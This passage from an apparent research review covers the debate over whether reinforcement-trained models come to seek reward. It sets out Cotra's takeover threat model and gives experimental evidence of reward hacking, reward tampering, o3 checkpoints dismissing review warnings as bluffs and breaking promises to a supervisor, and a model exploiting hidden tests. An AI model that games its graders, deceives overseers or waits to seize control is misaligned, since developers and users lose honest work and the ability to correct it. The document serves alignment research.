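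Cotra also describes evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would show that a pretrained model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red things, and correctly predict that it would approach purple things instead because that is a more natural result of gradient descent. They would have to make many such predictions in different domains. This is a demanding standard for her critics, and Cotra is also predicting what gradient descent will produce.

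### How natural a goal is reward?

Richard Ngo, then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, took a position between Cotra and Turner. He thought there was good reason to study models that want reward, since training reinforces policies for getting it. But he found Cotra's conclusion too strong. He expected reward to be a hard goal to learn, because it is abstract and not closely related to what a policy observes. He thought training might eventually produce this goal, but perhaps only in models well above human level, by which time AI would already have either solved alignment or killed everyone.

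Ngo also thought the goal became strange outside training. If Magma deployed a reward-seeker without planning to train on the results, its priority would be to persuade Magma to add the episode to the training data. Christiano answered that training would discourage this, because if Alex misbehaved to get Magma to use an episode, the misbehaviour would get a low reward and the update would make it less likely. Training would instead favour a model that maximises the reward it would get if Magma trained on the episode, and doesn't try to influence whether that happens.

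Christiano saw nothing especially unnatural about reward, which he considered another kind of data with a central role in training. Algorithms often train part of a model to predict it. He described a chain in which doing the task leads people to think the model did it, which leads to high reward, which leads to selection by gradient descent. A model that cares only about doing the task will score lower whenever people misjudge its work. He gave roughly even odds that models would pursue reward before they were capable enough to take over human work on alignment. He thought Ngo's points counted against certainty that AI would seize power to get reward, but not against a 50% chance of it.

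The disagreement narrowed when Ngo explained which goals he had in mind. He found it plausible that a model would pursue reward as a means to some other long-term goal, or value reward as an end within the current episode. He was sceptical only of a model that valued reward as an end *and* pursued it over the long term. Cotra put the chance that a model would care about some version of reward at about 50%, close to Turner's estimate for models caring about reward at least somewhat. Turner thought reward was very unlikely to dominate a model's other motives, but Cotra did not say how far it would.

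Turner later complained that Cotra's argument relies on the word "reward", which makes one guess about a model's long-term goals look more natural than the others. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the argument would still hold if the word were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". He is right about the comparison of scores, which doesn't depend on the name. But the replacement doesn't settle what a model would pursue in new situations, because several things led to reinforcement in training, including the evaluator's approval and the number in the database. Greenblatt himself thought it very unlikely that a model would care about the number. He also suspected that a basic precaution might defeat the threat if people could recognise the dangerous actions as bad. Developers could label examples of such actions and train another copy of the model to watch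 for them.

### Why Cotra expects takeover attempts

Cotra expects Alex to attempt a takeover whether or not it values reward. Once Magma deploys huge numbers of copies, people will soon be unable to follow their research, and human control will weaken. If the copies want reward, they can get more of it by seizing the process that produces it than by pleasing Magma, which can't always give the maximum because better work has to earn more than worse work. If they want something else, people could still stand in the way by retraining them or shutting them down. Cotra considers a benevolent goal possible but unlikely. Alex would have lost reward by acting on it openly whenever the evaluators were wrong, and if Alex had hidden it to score well, training would not have favoured it over any other hidden goal. Penalties for failed takeover attempts would mostly teach Alex to wait until it could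 succeed. All this assumes that Alex has goals that extend well beyond its current task. Christiano, who defends much of the argument, acknowledges that a model running on a mixture of learned habits would not lead to takeover in the same way.

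## Evidence on whether trained models seek reward

Suppose a coding model hardcodes the answers to three tests and writes that it is doing this to get a higher reward. As Turner noted, the model may be using the word "reward" loosely, repeating a pattern from its pretraining text, treating reward as a means to another end, or valuing reward as an end in itself. The model writes the same code and gets the same score in all four cases, so we cannot tell which is true from its behaviour alone.

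Researchers have tried to get around this problem by predicting which motives training will favour, and by changing what a model believes about its reward to see whether its behaviour changes. The second approach can show that a model is following reward, but it has not yet shown whether the model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### The terms of Turner's prediction

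In December 2025, in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner set out what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a credible result about a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

- When it has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without the reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks.
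- The behaviour came from standard training. Nobody told the system to maximise reward or finetuned it on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering stored scores or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. An unintended way of completing the task does not count.

A companion prediction also requires evidence that the behaviour doesn't come from what the model has read about AI. One way to provide this evidence would be to get the same result with a model whose pretraining text didn't mention AI.

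The third condition makes the prediction stricter than Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimizer, which concerned only the choice between reward and task. A model that reliably did what its grader rewards instead of what its users ask, but never tampered with the scoring system, would fit that definition and much of Cotra's description of playing the training game. Finding such a model could therefore support Cotra, but it would not settle Turner's prediction.

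It is also unclear where the reward signal begins. One commenter recalled a model that was told to minimise a function's running time and overwrote the timer to return zero, which the commenter thought looked like an attack on the reward. Another replied that a timer is an input to the reward function, much like a camera, but agreed that there are probably edge cases.

### Which motives training should favour

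In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris ask which motives lead to behaviour that gets those motives selected. They treat a model as a set of cognitive patterns that each influence its actions in some contexts. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. For example, when a model fixes a bug, the tests pass, the scorer gives a high reward, the update strengthens whatever produced the fix, and eventually the company deploys the resulting model. A model could aim at any step in this chain and get the same score, as long as each step reliably leads to the next.

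Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "fitness-seeker" for a model that aims at being selected, or at something closely tied to it, such as reward. A "schemer" tries to be selected as a means to a further goal, such as long-term power. A model might instead have many narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 follow-up, extends the concern about reward-seekers to fitness-seekers in general, including models that want influence once deployed.

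The behavioral selection model is compatible with both Turner's point that many aims fit the training data and Cotra's point that evaluators' mistakes penalise some of those aims. It doesn't determine which of the remaining aims a model will end up with, because that also depends on the model's prior inclinations. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says the framework also leaves out how a model's motives might change when it reflects on them.

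Which of these motives a model has matters after training. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argued that a fitness-seeker would more likely than not behave in deployment much as it did in training, and that its unwanted preferences would probably be limited in scope and time. The commenter considered a misaligned schemer close to the worst case for a takeover.

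#### How a trait can spread

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average value of a trait. If offspring inherit the trait unchanged, then

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

where *z* is the trait, *w* is fitness, and a bar means an average. To see how this works for a language model, let *z* be 1 for an answer whose reasoning mentions the grader and 0 for any other answer, and let reward play the part of fitness. Say that 20% of answers mention the grader and earn 0.8 on average, while the rest earn 0.6. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.032 and the average reward is 0.64. If training copied answers in proportion to their reward, the share that mention the grader would rise by 0.032 / 0.64 = 0.05, to 25%.

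The share would rise just as much if mentioning the grader only correlated with good answers and did nothing to improve them. In a toy experiment, the researchers rewarded a small policy only for a hidden quality of its actions. A trait correlated with this quality became more common, although the reward function didn't include it, and a negatively correlated trait became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not change. This supports Turner's view that reward strengthens what is already there, and that being rewarded for something is different from wanting it. It offers little reassurance about language models, though, because they already reason about graders without prompting. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also illustrates how the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries first.

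#### Why variety might favour reward

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, describes mathematically how two ways of doing a task compete. The learner can reason about how it will be scored, or it can use a "local skill" that involves no thought of reward. Either method can eventually earn a perfect score. Each improves faster the more the learner uses it, and progress in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. The post counts a model as reward-seeking whether it wants reward as an end or as a means, so it is about training-gamers in general.

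A simplified calculation shows why the number of environments matters. Let *p* be the probability that the learner reasons about reward, starting at *p*₀, and let *g* be the extra score this earns. In one environment, the push on the log-odds of reasoning about reward is *gp*(1 − *p*), as in the earlier example of deception. If this habit carries over fully between *N* environments, then while *p* is small

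$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx N g p^2 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \frac{1}{p(t)} \approx \frac{1}{p_0} - N g t$$

so the habit takes over at roughly *t* = 1/(*Ngp*₀). With *g* = 0.05 and *p*₀ = 1%, that is 2,000/*N* units of training. Now suppose that the learner perfects its local skills after 100 units, and that thinking about reward then has no further advantage. The habit wins the race only if there are more than 20 environments. If it starts ten times rarer, at 0.1%, it needs more than 200. In the post's own simulations, the boundary between the two outcomes was also roughly a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales.

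In the calculation, each extra environment adds more training. If total training were fixed instead, each local skill would get only a share of it and take *N* times as long to perfect, so the threshold would be the same. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research make a similar prediction in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

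Both results favour Cotra, who had argued informally that varied tasks would reward a general strategy. But *Physics of RL* assumes that reasoning about reward gives an average advantage and carries over at least as well as local skills, and a sceptic would question both assumptions. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well and is not reward-seeking. The general strategy that wins might be careful debugging, or working out what a user meant. Another objection was that thinking about reward has a downside and isn't worth learning if the model needs the local skill anyway. The post proposes testing its assumptions on small language models in which researchers can set the size of the advantage.

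### Tampering and reinforced reasoning

An early experiment tested directly for reward tampering. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained a version of Claude on a series of environments that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a chance to edit its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model edited it in 8 of 33,000 trials.

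Turner counts this as a correct prediction, and the rate is far below 70%. The result is good evidence that a model that learns to game easy tests doesn't quickly learn to rewrite its reward. However, the experiment is more than two years old and used a much weaker model than those of 2026. As Turner acknowledges, it also didn't test whether a model would choose actions for the sake of reward without tampering with it, which is how Cotra expects models to behave most of the time.

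*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (August 2025) concerns a different part of Turner's theory, the claim that training strengthens the thinking behind an answer as well as the answer. Researchers used a prompt that encouraged a model to cheat, discarded every answer in which it cheated, and trained the model on the remaining honest answers, with the encouragement removed from the prompt. The model cheated more often after training than before. The honest answers it was trained on included reasoning that dwelt on cheating, and the model learned from that reasoning too.

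This supports Turner's account of the mechanism but not his conclusion. In Cotra's argument, a perfect evaluator removes the advantage of playing the training game. Here the evaluation of outcomes was perfect, and cheating still increased. However, the researchers used a prompt to induce the thoughts of cheating, and trained the model to imitate selected answers instead of using a policy-gradient method. The experiment can't show how often such thoughts would arise and spread on their own, or whether the model valued reward.

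### What o3 did when a grader wanted something else

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. During its training, OpenAI saved checkpoints (intermediate versions of the model) from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple test of these checkpoints in which the instructions ask for one kind of number, such as an odd one, while a stray block of metadata suggests that a grader rewards even ones. A late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early one did. It did not follow the hint when the researchers renamed the reward field "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to more than the presence of a hint. It also decoded a hint written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. When the researchers warned it that people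 would review its reasoning if it disobeyed, it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

This looks much like choosing reward over the task, although a model may also disobey an instruction because it has convinced itself of a strange interpretation of what the tester wants. The released version of o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint did. Safety training may have weakened the tendency, or taught the model to recognise when it was being tested.

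#### Changing the model's beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) finetuned checkpoints on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what different parties prefer but did not show any AI acting on those preferences. They then gave the model ordinary tasks and observed whose preference it followed. This method doesn't rely on hints in the prompt, which a capable model might see through.

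Teaching a model only that the grader likes a certain coding style would have been ambiguous, because the model might infer that users like it too. So Højmark and colleagues always set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers a feature *f* and the developer prefers its opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. Their measure was

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

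where *R* is the share of outputs with feature *f*, *G* is the grader and *D* is the developer. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, one that always follows the developer has a gap of −1, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0.

They first measured three coding style choices, such as single or double quotes, at four checkpoints and on 14 evaluations. On average, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. Later checkpoints learning more from documents doesn't easily explain this, since that should have widened the other gaps too. The increase was strong on two of the four main evaluations, and the results were mixed on the other two.

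The researchers then tested the model's honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can't complete the work without that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards completing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
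| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before the researchers changed its beliefs, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Its behavior changed much more when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. It then mostly kept its promise, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

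This result partly meets Turner's conditions. In the runs with an honesty-loving grader, the late checkpoint gave up the task 91% of the time, above his 70% threshold. But some of that probably came from the documents drawing attention to honesty, because the early checkpoint gave up the task 76% of the time under the same belief. Two honesty tests are also not a diverse set of tasks. The tendency did grow during standard reinforcement learning, as the second condition requires. The result does not meet the third condition, because following a grader's preferences is different from interfering with the reward signal.

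The study supports the behavioural claim Cotra defended in her exchange with Turner. As training went on, the model relied more on what it believed would score well, even where that conflicted with its developers' wishes. The study does not show that the model valued reward as an end. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition covers both valuing reward as an end and valuing it as a means, and that the two look the same while someone is overseeing the model.

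People who have studied the late checkpoint disagree about whether it was a schemer or wanted reward within the episode. In the discussion under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one commenter argued that a schemer would be foolish to give itself away for such a trivial reward, so the model was probably close to wanting reward within the episode. Someone replied that the model had little to lose, since developers rarely respond to small misbehaviour with heavy retraining, and that its reasoning was so convoluted that it allowed almost any interpretation. The reply seems right that the reasoning can establish little, though its writer also doubted that this particular model was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal.

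#### How far the result extends

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average grader gap on one style feature from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 points for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The invented documents didn't mention the cheats the models had learned, so the first model at least seems to have picked up a broader tendency to please graders. This suggests that training a model to engage in specification gaming can also push it towards seeking reward.

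The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a course project that applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This favours Turner, since it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning reliably produces reward-seeking, but the evidence is weak. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make their documents work, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

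Models also show signs of reward-directed thinking that they don't write down. On tests designed to elicit it, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader during coding tasks, its behaviour changed and its reward fell. In his debate with Christiano, Turner had doubted that an agent would need to represent where its reward is stored, but this model did represent its grader, and doing so helped it score. The changes were mostly to habits of style and presentation, though, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour, so the result doesn't show that pleasing the grader was the model's main aim.

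Some models also act to find out how they are scored. In June 2026, as Højmark and colleagues note, the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. This behavior fits Cotra's picture of models that study their evaluators, but it does not show whether the model valued a high score for its own sake.
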